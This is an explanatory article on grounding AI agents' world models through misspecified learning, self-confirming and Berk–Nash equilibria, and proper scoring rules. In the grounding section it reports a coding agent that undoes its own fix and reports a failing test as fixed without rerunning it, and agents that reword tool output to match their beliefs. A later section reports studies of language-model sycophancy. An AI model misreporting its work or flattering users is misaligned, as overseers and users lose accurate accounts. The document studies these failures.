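# Grounding an AI agent's world model in external observations: misspecification, overconfidence and feedback from the environment

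## What a world model is and what it means to ground one

A world model is whatever an AI agent uses to predict what will happen next and what its own actions will cause. It lets the agent compare several actions before taking any of them, but the comparison is only as good as the predictions. The agent's actions also determine which parts of the world it observes, so an agent with a wrong model may never observe the evidence that would correct it. Grounding a world model means checking its predictions against measurements from outside the agent and correcting the model when they are wrong.

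Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the term to an early control system by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a separate module learned to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. In 2018 David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea with neural networks and showed that an agent could train entirely inside simulations that such networks generated. Researchers still disagree about how much the term covers. Some use it to mean a learned rule for predicting the next state, plus a predictor of reward. Others mean a general simulator that can also work out what would have happened under a different action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, takes a broad view in which a model needs to reproduce only the details of reality that matter for its purpose.

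### The loop of prediction and action

A home heating controller might have to bring the living room to 20 degrees by seven in the morning. It reads a thermometer, then predicts the temperature at seven for firing the boiler at five and for waiting until six. It picks one of these options, and at seven it reads the thermometer again. A robot or a coding agent goes through the same loop of observation, prediction, action and new observation.

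In the notation that Zhu uses, the house has a state *s*, which includes the warmth of every wall and the draught under the door. The controller receives only an observation *o*, the thermometer reading. Its history *h* is the list of everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that turns this history into the next action *a*. The world model is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and a candidate action:

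p_θ(o_{t+1} | h_t, a_t)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. Training usually means finding the θ that gives the recorded observations the highest total log-probability. Every term in that total comes from a step that someone or something took. If no one has ever fired this boiler at three in the morning, the model's prediction for that action is extrapolation.

An agent can use a new observation to correct its estimate of the present state, and it can also use it to change θ. Engineers call the first use filtering. The agent predicts the state with its model, then adjusts the estimate by Bayes' rule when the reading arrives. Classical filtering takes the model as given, so a controller that only filters will start each morning from the right temperature but keep misjudging how fast the house warms up.

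### Trained simulators and written beliefs

In current work, "world model" refers to two different things. The first is a trained simulator. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and image prompts into photorealistic worlds that a user can explore in real time. Jack Parker-Holder, a research lead on Genie, explained in heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* that the user presses a button for left, right or forward, and the model computes the next frame. Other simulators predict a compressed internal code, often called a latent representation, instead of pixels. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) proposes that agents do most of their practice inside such simulators wherever real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous.

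The other kind has no separate network. A language-model agent, such as a coding assistant that reads files and runs commands, carries beliefs about its situation in its context, the text the model receives at each step. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) lists seven things such an agent must track: facts about the domain, what its tools do, how the environment responds, its own abilities, other people and agents, the task, and causes and effects. Most current systems scatter this information across prompts, model weights, stored notes and program code, which makes it hard to inspect. Some designs write it out explicitly. The agent in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) records its goal, its location, what it is holding and every object seen so far, and it can mark a container as open, closed or unknown. The "unknown" value matters because it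 lets the agent record that it has not looked.

Written beliefs can be accurate when an agent forms them and later go out of date. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had a coding agent read a shop's configuration file, which set free shipping at orders of 100. The threshold then changed to 50 without the agent seeing it, and the agent wrongly answered that an order of 60 did not qualify. Liu and colleagues then built 40 question-answering tasks in which a decisive fact in a file changes just after the agent has read it. With no warning of the change, the agents answered 20 of the 40 correctly with Claude Sonnet 5, 15 with GLM 5.2 and 24 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. All three models got all 40 right when nothing changed. Because the test forces a change in every task, these results measure how well agents cope with stale facts, not how common stale facts are.

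An agent can replace a false line in its notes after one new reading. An error in a simulator's weights is harder to fix, because it can affect every prediction that depends on them and usually takes retraining to correct. Language-model agents have both kinds of error, since their general expectations about files, people and tools are also stored in weights.

### Why capable agents need a world model

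An agent might seem able to do without a model, by learning directly which action pays off in which situation. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent cannot avoid learning one if it can reach a wide enough variety of multi-step goals. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible, fixed transition probabilities, and a route from every state to every other. The agent must handle goals made of up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success must never fall below (1 − δ) times the best achievable. The proof offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, roughly "try this action many times and see outcome X at most *k* times" and "see it more than *k* times". The agent's first move reveals which goal it treats as more likely to succeed. Raising *k* until the choice flips reveals the probability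 of X. An outside observer can recover each transition probability *P* from the agent's behaviour alone, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a flawless agent with goals of depth 51, the bound allows an error of 0.1 on a transition that happens half the time and about 0.02 on one that happens once in a hundred tries. The second error is twice the probability itself, so an agent can satisfy every condition of the theorem and still treat a rare accident as impossible. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Richens and colleagues also note that they prove only that the policy contains a model, which leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

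Later work relaxes the assumptions, but this limit remains. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes good performance only on average over the test goals, and points out that no theorem of this type can guarantee that an agent draws distinctions its goals never test. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. The extension depends on the goals referring to the true state of the world. If they refer only to the agent's observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the state behind them. General competence is therefore evidence that an agent's world model is good in the areas its goals have tested.

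### How to describe a model's errors

A learner's model class is the set of all models it could end up with. For a neural network, that is every function its weights can express and its training can reach. If the true process lies outside the class, the class is misspecified, and no amount of data will make the model correct.

The standard measure of distance between a model *q* and the true distribution *p* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

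KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

The divergence is the average log-probability lost by predicting with *q* instead of *p*. It is zero only when the two agree, and infinite if the model gives probability zero to something that can happen. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time and the model treats it as fair. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5), or about 0.082 per flip. This adds up over repeated flips, so a sequence of 100 flips with 70 heads is about 3,700 times as likely under the true probabilities as under the fair-coin model.

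Suppose the model class contains only coins whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. The best-fitting model, the member of the class with the smallest divergence from the data, is 0.6. Its divergence is about 0.022, and a million more flips would not reduce it. An agent's model makes a separate prediction for each situation and action, and the divergence is an average over these predictions, weighted by how often each situation and action appear together in the data. A model can therefore have a tiny average divergence and still be badly wrong about an action the agent hardly ever takes.

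Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If the heating controller is calibrated and gives an 80% chance of reaching 20 degrees on each of a hundred mornings, it reaches that temperature on about eighty of them. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. A weather model that gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is well calibrated over the year, but it doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

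Probabilities also combine two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and observations could reduce it. The other kind comes from randomness in the world and remains however much one learns. Someone who knows a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin and starts out treating every bias as equally likely also gives 50%. After ten heads in a row, the first person still gives 50%, while the second, by Bayes' rule, gives 11/12, or about 92%.

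When a model is misspecified, its epistemic uncertainty can shrink even though its estimate stays wrong. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 but a Bayesian learner considers only values between 0.4 and 0.6, more flips will concentrate nearly all its belief near 0.6. Its posterior will show almost no epistemic uncertainty, but its estimate will still be off by about 0.1.

### What grounding requires

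A grounded world model makes a prediction before the outcome is known. This prediction is then compared with a measurement that the agent did not produce. If the two disagree, the model changes or loses influence over what the agent does.

The prediction has to come before the observation because almost any outcome can be explained afterwards. If a controller records that the temperature will be between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees at seven, the reading can show that it was wrong. Without a recorded prediction, it could attribute 17 degrees to a draught or 23 degrees to a sunny spell, so neither reading would test its model.

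The measurement has to come from outside the model because a model can be perfectly internally consistent without being accurate. In an extreme case Zhu gives, a model is trained to predict its own internal code, but the code is the same constant for every input, so every prediction is exactly right and carries no information. Upreti and colleagues describe a more familiar case, in which a coding agent edits a file twice, undoes its own first correction, and reports the failing test as fixed without running it again. Running the test would have provided an external measurement. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, add that more reasoning cannot repair an outdated belief when the missing fact exists only in the environment. In their test environments, they compare an agent's stored beliefs with the true values field by field, so an agent with eight of ten fields correct scores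 0.8, whether or not it finished its task. An external reading can also be wrong, as when a thermometer mounted above a radiator reads warm in a freezing room.

Grounding also requires an agent to revise its model when observations contradict it. According to Upreti and colleagues, current agents can paraphrase a tool's output to agree with their existing beliefs, even when it contradicts them. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) tries to prevent this with a fixed rule that the agent must immediately remove any written belief that conflicts with a direct observation. Yang similarly argues that data from real trials should improve a trained simulator as well as the agent that practises in it.

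### Why a model is wrong

When a prediction fails, the remedy depends on the cause. The simplest cause is too little data. The heating controller cannot determine from three nights of readings whether the house holds heat well or the week was mild, but it can after more nights of the same kind of readings.

More nights of data cannot correct a model whose class excludes the truth. Suppose the controller can fit only straight lines, in which each hour of boiler time adds the same number of degrees. Real houses warm quickly at first and then more slowly, as more heat leaks out. Extra data will identify the best-fitting straight line, but that line will still be wrong. Zhu describes a related problem in simulators trained on plain video with no record of actions. They average over whatever the people or machines in the footage happened to do, so an agent cannot use them to predict what a particular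 action would cause. The stale shipping threshold is partly the same problem, because an agent that treats a file as fixed once read has a model that excludes edits by anyone else.

The remaining cause is poor coverage, which means that the data don't adequately represent the situations and actions the model will have to predict. If the controller only ever runs the boiler for one or two hours, a straight line may fit those mornings almost perfectly, and the error shows only when someone asks for five hours. Testing the model on held-out mornings won't reveal the error, because they come from the same narrow range. Poor coverage is especially a problem for an agent that plans, since a search for the best plan can settle on one that looks good only because the model overrates it. This is called model exploitation. The agent's own choices also produce much of its data. If its model wrongly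 predicts that long boiler runs waste fuel, the agent won't try them, and the model becomes self-confirming, meaning that it is false but the data the agent collects keep agreeing with it.

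## How a wrong model comes to fit the data it produces

An agent can keep a wrong belief about an action because it never tries that action, like the heating controller that avoids long boiler runs. If its model class doesn't include the true model, it can also settle on a wrong belief about actions it takes every day. In the 1960s, statisticians worked out what a learner with a wrong model class comes to believe when it only observes. Economists later studied learners that act on their beliefs, which makes the data depend on the model.

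### Data the learner does not influence

Suppose a learner watches a process it cannot affect. It assigns a prior probability to each of a set of candidate models and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, dropped the usual assumption that one of the candidates is true. He proved that, under certain conditions, the learner's belief still narrows to the best-fitting candidates, those with the smallest KL divergence from the true process.

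Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, show how fast this happens. Take a group of candidates that all fit worse than the best one, and let ρ be the gap between the smallest divergence in the group and the smallest divergence of all. After *t* observations, the probability that the learner still gives to the group has shrunk roughly in proportion to

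e^(−ρt)

With each new observation, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two candidates by the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to that observation. Each observation therefore adds one term to the log-odds. By the law of large numbers, the average of these terms approaches the difference between the two candidates' divergences. A candidate that fits slightly worse therefore loses the same amount of log-odds, on average, with every observation.

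In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a coin is fair, but the learner considers only four possible chances of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the truth are about 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the learner becomes certain of 0.6, which has the smallest. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the evidence favours 0.6 over 0.3, its closest rival, by about 800 to 1. After 200 flips with 100 heads, the ratio is about 630,000 to 1. The calculation compares the candidates only with each other, so the learner's certainty doesn't measure how well 0.6 fits the data.

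Now suppose the learner considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which fit a fair coin equally badly. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. If the learner starts with even odds, the odds become 3 raised to the power of the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is a random walk with no drift, so it returns to zero again and again but also reaches every level in both directions. A lead of ten heads gives odds of 59,049 to 1, and after 10,000 flips the lead of heads or tails is typically closer to 100. The learner is nearly certain almost all the time, but it keeps switching between 0.25 and 0.75 forever. Berk had given an example of this kind to show that beliefs need not converge when the model is wrong.

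Learners that don't use Bayes' rule also converge to the same best-fitting models. Esponda and Pouzo note that White proved this in 1982 for maximum likelihood, which picks the θ with the highest total log-probability and is the usual way to train a simulator. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended Berk's result to models with infinitely many parameters.

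### Beliefs about actions the agent never takes

When an agent acts, its choices determine how much each of the model's errors counts. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action *a*, Q(·|a) the true distribution of results after that action, and Q_θ(·|a) the distribution that the model with parameters θ predicts. The agent's data then favour the θ that minimises

K(σ, θ) = Σ_a σ(a) · KL( Q(·|a) ‖ Q_θ(·|a) )

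An action the agent never takes contributes nothing to the data, so the model can predict anything about it without fitting the data any worse.

In game theory, a self-confirming equilibrium is a situation in which each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the players follow their strategies (Fudenberg and Levine, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, 1993). Beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong. Pierpaolo Battigalli had developed the idea in a 1987 thesis. It also applies to a single agent acting in an environment without opponents. The agent takes the actions that are best according to its model and observes what the model predicts, so it has no reason to change its model or its behavior.

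Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, give an example in which a central bank chooses each period between a floating exchange rate and a peg to the dollar. A boom gives the bank a payoff of 1 under floating and 1.5 under the peg, and a speculative attack on the currency reduces its payoff by 1. Floating brings a boom half the time and never an attack. The peg would bring a boom five times in six and an attack 10% of the time, so its average payoff per period is 1.15, against 0.5 for floating. The bank knows that the risk of attack under the peg is either 10% or 90%, but not which. If it starts out nearly sure that the risk is 90%, it floats, sees no attacks and learns nothing about the peg, so it keeps floating forever. This can happen even to a bank that cares a great deal about the future, if it starts out sure enough.

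The bank also has a misspecified belief about booms. It thinks their probability under floating is either one third or two thirds, when it is really one half. These two values fit equally badly, so the bank's belief keeps swinging between them, as it did for the learner with two biased coins. The swings don't affect what the bank does, because floating looks better under either value as long as an attack on the peg seems likely.

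The bank's mistake lasts because the bank underrates the action it has not tried. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* contrasts this with a problem that the economist Robert Lucas described, in which a policy maker adopts a new policy in the mistaken belief that it will work. The results then provide evidence that the belief was wrong. An agent that overrates an untried action will tend to try it and discover the mistake, but an agent that underrates one may never find out.

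Caution makes this worse. Battigalli, Cerreia Vioglio and colleagues (2015) studied agents that dislike ambiguity, meaning they avoid gambles with unknown odds. An agent that keeps to one strategy eventually learns the odds of that strategy's payoffs, but not those of the alternatives. Stronger aversion to ambiguity makes the alternatives less attractive and so enlarges the set of self-confirming equilibria.

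### Berk–Nash equilibrium

The central bank could correct its belief about attacks by pegging the currency for long enough, since the true risk is one of the two values it considers. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, developed a concept for agents whose model class leaves out the truth, so that experience alone may not correct them. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of action shares σ together with a belief μ about the parameters θ that meets two conditions:

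1. Every action with a positive share gives the highest expected payoff according to μ.
2. μ gives probability only to parameters that minimise K(σ, θ), the divergence weighted by those same action shares.

The agent's actions depend on its belief, and its belief depends on the data those actions produce. The actions and the belief are in equilibrium when the belief leads to those actions and the resulting data lead back to the same belief. Nash equilibrium also requires actions to follow from beliefs, but it requires the beliefs to be correct instead of requiring them to follow from the data.

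In a self-confirming equilibrium, the agent is wrong only about things it does not observe. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, it can also be wrong about the results of actions it takes all the time, because no model it can consider gets them right. Esponda and Pouzo prove that when the model class contains the truth, every Berk–Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. If the agent's data also determine a unique prediction for every action, including the ones it doesn't take, the equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. Macroeconomists sometimes use "self-confirming equilibrium" more loosely. In QuantEcon's *Self-Confirming Equilibria*, a government fits a possibly wrong Phillips curve, which relates unemployment to inflation, and the data it observes confirm its beliefs.

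One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples comes from a story told by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises the performance, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the feedback has no effect. Because of regression to the mean, a student who did badly will usually do better next time, and one who did well will usually do worse. The instructor's model class excludes this, since it takes the second performance to be the first plus an effect of the feedback. The instructor therefore concludes from experience that criticism helps and praise hurts.

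The error then changes the instructor's behaviour. Insincere feedback brings a penalty that grows with the distance between the performance and the average. If the penalty is two points for every point of distance, the instructor ends up praising only performances more than about 0.88 standard deviations above the average and criticising the rest, about 81% of students. An instructor who understood regression to the mean would criticise 50%. The instructor has plenty of data on both praise and criticism, so the mistake doesn't come from leaving an action untried.

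### An agent that settles on too little effort

Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 survey also describes an overconfident agent, a special case of a model that Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack published in 2018. Each period the agent chooses an effort *a* and observes its output, which is

output = (ability + effort) × return + noise

where the noise has a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Suppose the agent's true ability is 1, but it is sure that its ability is 2 and never revises this. The true return is 2. The agent does not know the return and estimates it from output. Effort costs a²/2.

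At a constant effort *a*, real output averages (1 + a) × 2, while a model with return θ predicts (2 + a) × θ. The best-fitting θ makes the two equal:

θ = 2(1 + a) / (2 + a)

This is below 2 for every level of effort, because the agent expects more from its ability than it gets and attributes the shortfall to a low return. Given θ, it chooses the effort that maximises (2 + a)θ − a²/2, which is a = θ. In equilibrium both equations hold, so a(2 + a) = 2(1 + a), which simplifies to a² = 2. The agent settles at an effort of √2, or about 1.41, and believes the return is also √2.

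| Effort | Real mean output | Mean output the agent predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 1.41 | 4.83 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 6.00 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 8.00 | 7.07 |

The model's prediction is exact only at the effort level the agent chooses. The predicted noise is also correct, so no amount of output at that level would let a statistical test reject the model. Trials at other levels would expose the error, but the agent expects them to lower its payoff. The best effort is actually 2, which gives an average payoff of 6 − 2 = 4 per period. The agent averages 4.83 − 1 = 3.83, about 0.17 less.

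The agent can reach this point from a better one by learning. Suppose it begins by believing, correctly, that the return is 2. It chooses the best effort, 2, and expects an output of 8, but output averages only 6. The return that best fits this result is 1.5, so the agent cuts its effort to 1.5. Output then averages 5 instead of the expected 5.25, and refitting to the new results gives a return of 1.43. The next two rounds give estimates of 1.417 and 1.415. Each new estimate fits the latest data better than the previous one but moves the agent further from the best effort.

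The central bank would lose its false belief if it tried the peg often enough, but the overconfident agent would still underestimate the return even with output from every level of effort, as long as it kept its ability fixed at 2. Its estimate would be a weighted average of the values that the formula for θ gives at those levels, and all of those values are below 2.

A wrong model class doesn't always lead to a wrong action. In another example from their 2016 paper, Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who thinks it is constant. Suppose she pays 20% of her income in tax overall and 40% of the last pound she earns. If she assumes that tax is proportional to income, she estimates a rate of about 20% and works too much. If she instead fits a straight line that need not pass through zero, she estimates a slope of about 40% and works the right amount.

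Her straight-line model is also false, but it correctly predicts what a little more work would bring her, which is all she needs for the decision. The overconfident agent, by contrast, predicts its level of output perfectly but thinks an extra unit of effort yields 1.41 when it really yields 2. Its model would pass a check of how accurately it predicts outcomes at the current action, even though the decision depends on how outcomes change with the action.

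### A monopolist that never settles

An agent with a misspecified model may also never settle on an action. In an example that goes back to Yaw Nyarko's 1991 work, and which Esponda and Pouzo work out in both papers, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Sales average 34 units at a price of 2 and 2 units at a price of 10. Average revenue is therefore 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one, so the monopolist should always charge 2.

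The monopolist does not know these figures. It believes that average sales equal α − β × price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Matching the true figures would require α = 42 and β = 4, both outside these ranges. If the monopolist charges only the low price of 2, the best fit is α = 40 and β = 3. This model correctly predicts sales at the low price, but it predicts sales of 10 at the high price of 10, for a revenue of 100, so the monopolist switches to the high price. If it charges only the high price, every best-fitting model correctly predicts sales of 2 there and predicts sales of between 26.8 and 30 at the low price. Revenue at the low price then seems to be at least 53.6, far more than the 20 it is making, so it switches back.

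Neither price can be an equilibrium by itself. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in 1/36 of periods and believes that α = 40 and β = 10/3, which makes the two prices seem equally profitable. It never deliberately mixes them. When it has charged 10 more often than that, the extra data from that price raise its estimate of β and make the lower price look better. When it has charged 10 less often, the reverse happens. The price never settles, but the share of periods at 10 tends to 1/36.

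Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, developed the method behind this result. They showed that a learner's long-run beliefs depend on how often it has taken each action, so tracking those frequencies is enough to work out the beliefs. They also found cases in which even the frequencies never settle.

Unlike the overconfident agent, the monopolist makes predictions that its own data contradict. In equilibrium it expects sales of about 6.7 at the high price but sees an average of 2. It keeps the model because the alternatives it can consider fit its data worse overall, and because it charges the high price so seldom that the error has little weight in the fit. The error also doesn't show up in total revenue. At the best fit, the overestimate of revenue at the high price exactly cancels the underestimate at the low price,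 so predicted and actual revenue both average 66.7. The monopolist would have to compare predictions with results at each price separately to see the error.

### Which equilibria can last

Esponda and Pouzo proved in 2016 that if an agent's behaviour settles down, it settles at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. The converse is false, since an agent may never reach a given equilibrium or may not stay there. Fudenberg and colleagues worked out which equilibria can last for agents with finitely many actions and possible outcomes, including agents patient enough to give up some payoff now to gain information.

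Fudenberg and colleagues' first result concerns ties between best-fitting models. Suppose customers' values for a seller's product are spread evenly from 3 to 7, but the seller believes the range is either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half the customers buy. The first range predicts three eighths and the second five eighths, so they fit equally badly. A price of 5 is the best choice if the range is 2 to 10, which makes it a Berk–Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one. But the seller's belief swings between the two ranges, and eventually a run of customers who don't buy convinces it that the range is 0 to 8, so it lowers the price. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that an action can be a long-run outcome only if it is a best choice under each of the tied models, where models that make the same predictions for that action count as one. They call such an action a uniform Berk–Nash equilibrium.

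Under a stronger condition, an agent that comes near an equilibrium will stay there. The equilibrium action must be the single best choice under every belief confined to the best-fitting models. If the agent's beliefs start close enough to those models, it will then settle on that action for good, with a probability as close to one as desired. Fudenberg and colleagues proved that this condition is also necessary. Patience does not help the agent escape, because once its beliefs are this concentrated, it sees too little value in experimenting to make up for the lower payoff it expects.

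When more than one equilibrium is stable in this way, chance can decide between them. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a seller that produces 1 or 2 units. A rival sees this choice and then also produces 1 or 2 units. The rival produces 2 units two thirds of the time if the seller produced 1, and one third of the time if the seller produced 2. The seller's profit is a(4.5 − a − y), where *a* is its own output and *y* is the rival's. Producing 2 units earns the seller 2.33 on average, and producing 1 earns it 1.83.

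The seller wrongly believes that the rival doesn't see its choice. When it produces 1 unit, it sees a rival that usually produces 2, and it calculates that producing 2 against such a rival would earn only 1.67. When it produces 2 units, it sees a rival that usually produces 1, and producing 2 looks best. Each output therefore leads to observations that give the seller reason to keep choosing it. The seller has some chance of settling on either output from any starting belief that rules out none of the possible frequencies for the rival's output. Fudenberg and colleagues proved this for any agent that thinks its actions don't affect the outcomes it observes. It doesn't hold in general, because the central bank's peg is also a stable equilibrium, but a bank that starts out sufficiently afraid of an attack has no chance of reaching it.

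In some problems, the agent ends up choosing the same action whatever it first believed. Esponda and Pouzo describe a way to check for this, which they call Berk–Nash rationalizability. One starts with all possible actions, removes those that no belief could justify given the data that the remaining actions can produce, and repeats. For the overconfident agent, the best-fitting return always lies between 1 and 2, whatever efforts produced the data, so only efforts in that range remain after the first round. Those efforts produce estimates between 1.33 and 1.5, so the second round leaves only efforts between those values, and the third narrows the range to between 1.40 and 1.43. In the end only √2 remains. When a single action remains, the agent settles on it with probability one, so the overconfident agent ends up at √2 whatever it first believed about the return.

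The monopolist's endless switching depends partly on its having only two prices. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, studied agents that choose from a continuous range of actions and try to learn one unknown quantity, such as the usefulness of a new fertiliser. These agents can explain any output they observe by some value of the outside conditions. With normally distributed noise and limits on how badly the agent misreads its results, beliefs and actions converge with probability one to a stable point. If a belief moves slightly away from that point in either direction, the resulting observations pull it back. There can be several such points, and in one example early observations determine whether an agent ends up too optimistic or too pessimistic about the economy.

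A small misspecification can cause a large error. Esponda and Pouzo give an example, based on work by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which an agent tries to learn its own ability. Its chance of success is its effort times its ability, plus a base rate. Suppose its ability is either 0.2 or 0.4 and is really 0.2, and the base rate is 0.21 but the agent takes it to be 0.20. The agent makes an effort only while it is unsure of its ability, and reduces that effort as it becomes sure. At an effort of 0.04, the true success rate is 0.218. The agent's model predicts 0.208 for an ability of 0.2 and 0.216 for an ability of 0.4, so the wrong ability fits better. Whenever the agent comes close to the correct belief, it cuts its effort and its results begin to favour the wrong belief, which makes the correct belief unstable and the wrong one stable. This happens however small the error in the base rate is,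 because the agent's effort falls towards zero as it becomes sure.

### Agents whose actions change the state

All the agents so far face the same choice every period, but the actions of a robot or a coding agent also change the situation it faces next. *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2021) extends Berk–Nash equilibrium to this case. The agent's model now predicts the next state from the present state and the action, as a trained simulator does. The divergence is weighted by how often each state–action pair occurs, so errors about states the agent doesn't reach or actions it doesn't take don't increase it. A third equilibrium condition requires that the agent's actions and the true behaviour of the environment together keep the frequencies of the states constant.

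The link between equilibrium and long-run behaviour is weaker here. Esponda and Pouzo prove that steady behaviour corresponds to an equilibrium if the agent believes that the present state has no effect on the next one, if its data would determine a unique best-fitting prediction whatever it did, or if it keeps visiting every state. They show by example that when none of these conditions holds, there may be no fixed belief that accounts for the agent's steady behaviour, even if its model class contains the truth. A robot in a real building will never visit every state, and a model flexible enough to describe the building will usually leave many predictions undetermined. For such agents, the theory explains how a false model can persist but is less useful for predicting which false model will persist.

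Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply the theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*, including to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a model can't represent the difference between a user's approval and a correct answer. Agreeable answers win approval, so the belief that best fits the data is that those answers are correct, and they then seem to be the best ones to give. In their analysis, sycophancy can be a stable equilibrium or part of a cycle, depending on the rewards. They tested six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, and report that the models behaved as predicted, acting safely only in narrow ranges of the rewards.

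Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should work on what a model can believe, since changing its rewards may not be enough. That advice assumes that a language model learns roughly as the theory's agents do, by settling on the best-fitting belief and acting on it. The experiments are some evidence for this, but they measure behaviour, and a model could behave the same way without holding the beliefs the theory attributes to it.

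## Scoring predictions and detecting that the model is wrong

To find out whether a world model is wrong, an evaluator must choose what it should predict and record the prediction before the outcome is known. The evaluator then scores the prediction against a measurement the model can't influence, and tests whether the scores are worse than chance would explain. The choice of what to predict limits which errors the tests can find. A forecast of the monopolist's total revenue, for example, would pass every test, even though separate forecasts for its two prices would soon fail.

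### Choosing what to predict and how to measure it

The most useful predictions are about quantities that determine which action is best. The overconfident agent would learn nothing from another forecast at its usual level of effort, because its model is exact at that level. A forecast at a higher level would help it decide whether to work harder. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about robots. A model can generate a plausible future without capturing how the robot's actions change it, and neither plausibility nor realistic video shows that the model improves decisions.

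For each prediction, the record should contain the action, the time of the measurement and a probability for each possible outcome. The record should cover every prediction, because gaps can make a model look better than it is. For example, if a delivery robot logs the result of a trip only when it gets back to base, its record will leave out the trips on which it got stuck.

Prediction error should be measured in units that don't depend on the model. Many simulators predict their own internal code, so training can reduce the error by making the code less informative. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, describe a simulator trained without the component that keeps its codes spread out. Its prediction error fell by a factor of about 10,000, but agents that planned with it succeeded less often on every task.

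Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, avoided this problem by translating codes into physical quantities such as positions and angles. They trained a decoder on the codes of real observations, froze it, and applied it to both the code of the real next observation and the code the model had predicted. They took the difference between the two errors as the predictor's contribution. This difference is zero for a perfect predictor, however bad the decoder is. In one task, where a simulated robot arm moves a cube, the difference was only 0.3% of the total error. Almost all the error also appeared with the real observation's code, so the total was nearly useless for judging the predictor.

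### Scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a probability forecast and an outcome into a penalty. It is proper if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to state the true probabilities. If *Q* is the true distribution, *P* any forecast, and S(P, Q) the expected penalty, then a proper rule satisfies

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q)

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, in 1950. His score is the squared difference (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability of an event and *y* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened.

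The absolute difference |p − y| isn't a proper scoring rule. The table gives the expected penalties for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time.

| Stated chance of success | Absolute difference | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

An agent trained to minimise the absolute difference would learn to claim certainty, but under either of the other rules it does best by stating 70%.

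Every expected score has a part due to randomness in the world, which no forecaster could avoid, and a part due to the forecaster's error. For the logarithmic score, the second part is the KL divergence. For the Brier score, it is the squared difference between the stated and true probabilities, which is 0.04 for an agent that claims 90% when the true probability is 70%. That agent has an expected Brier score of 0.25, and so does a perfect forecaster of a fair coin. Because the score alone doesn't show which model is wrong, evaluators usually compare two forecasters on the same events.

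For a quantity such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. With *X* and *X′* as two independent draws from the forecast and *y* as the reading, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

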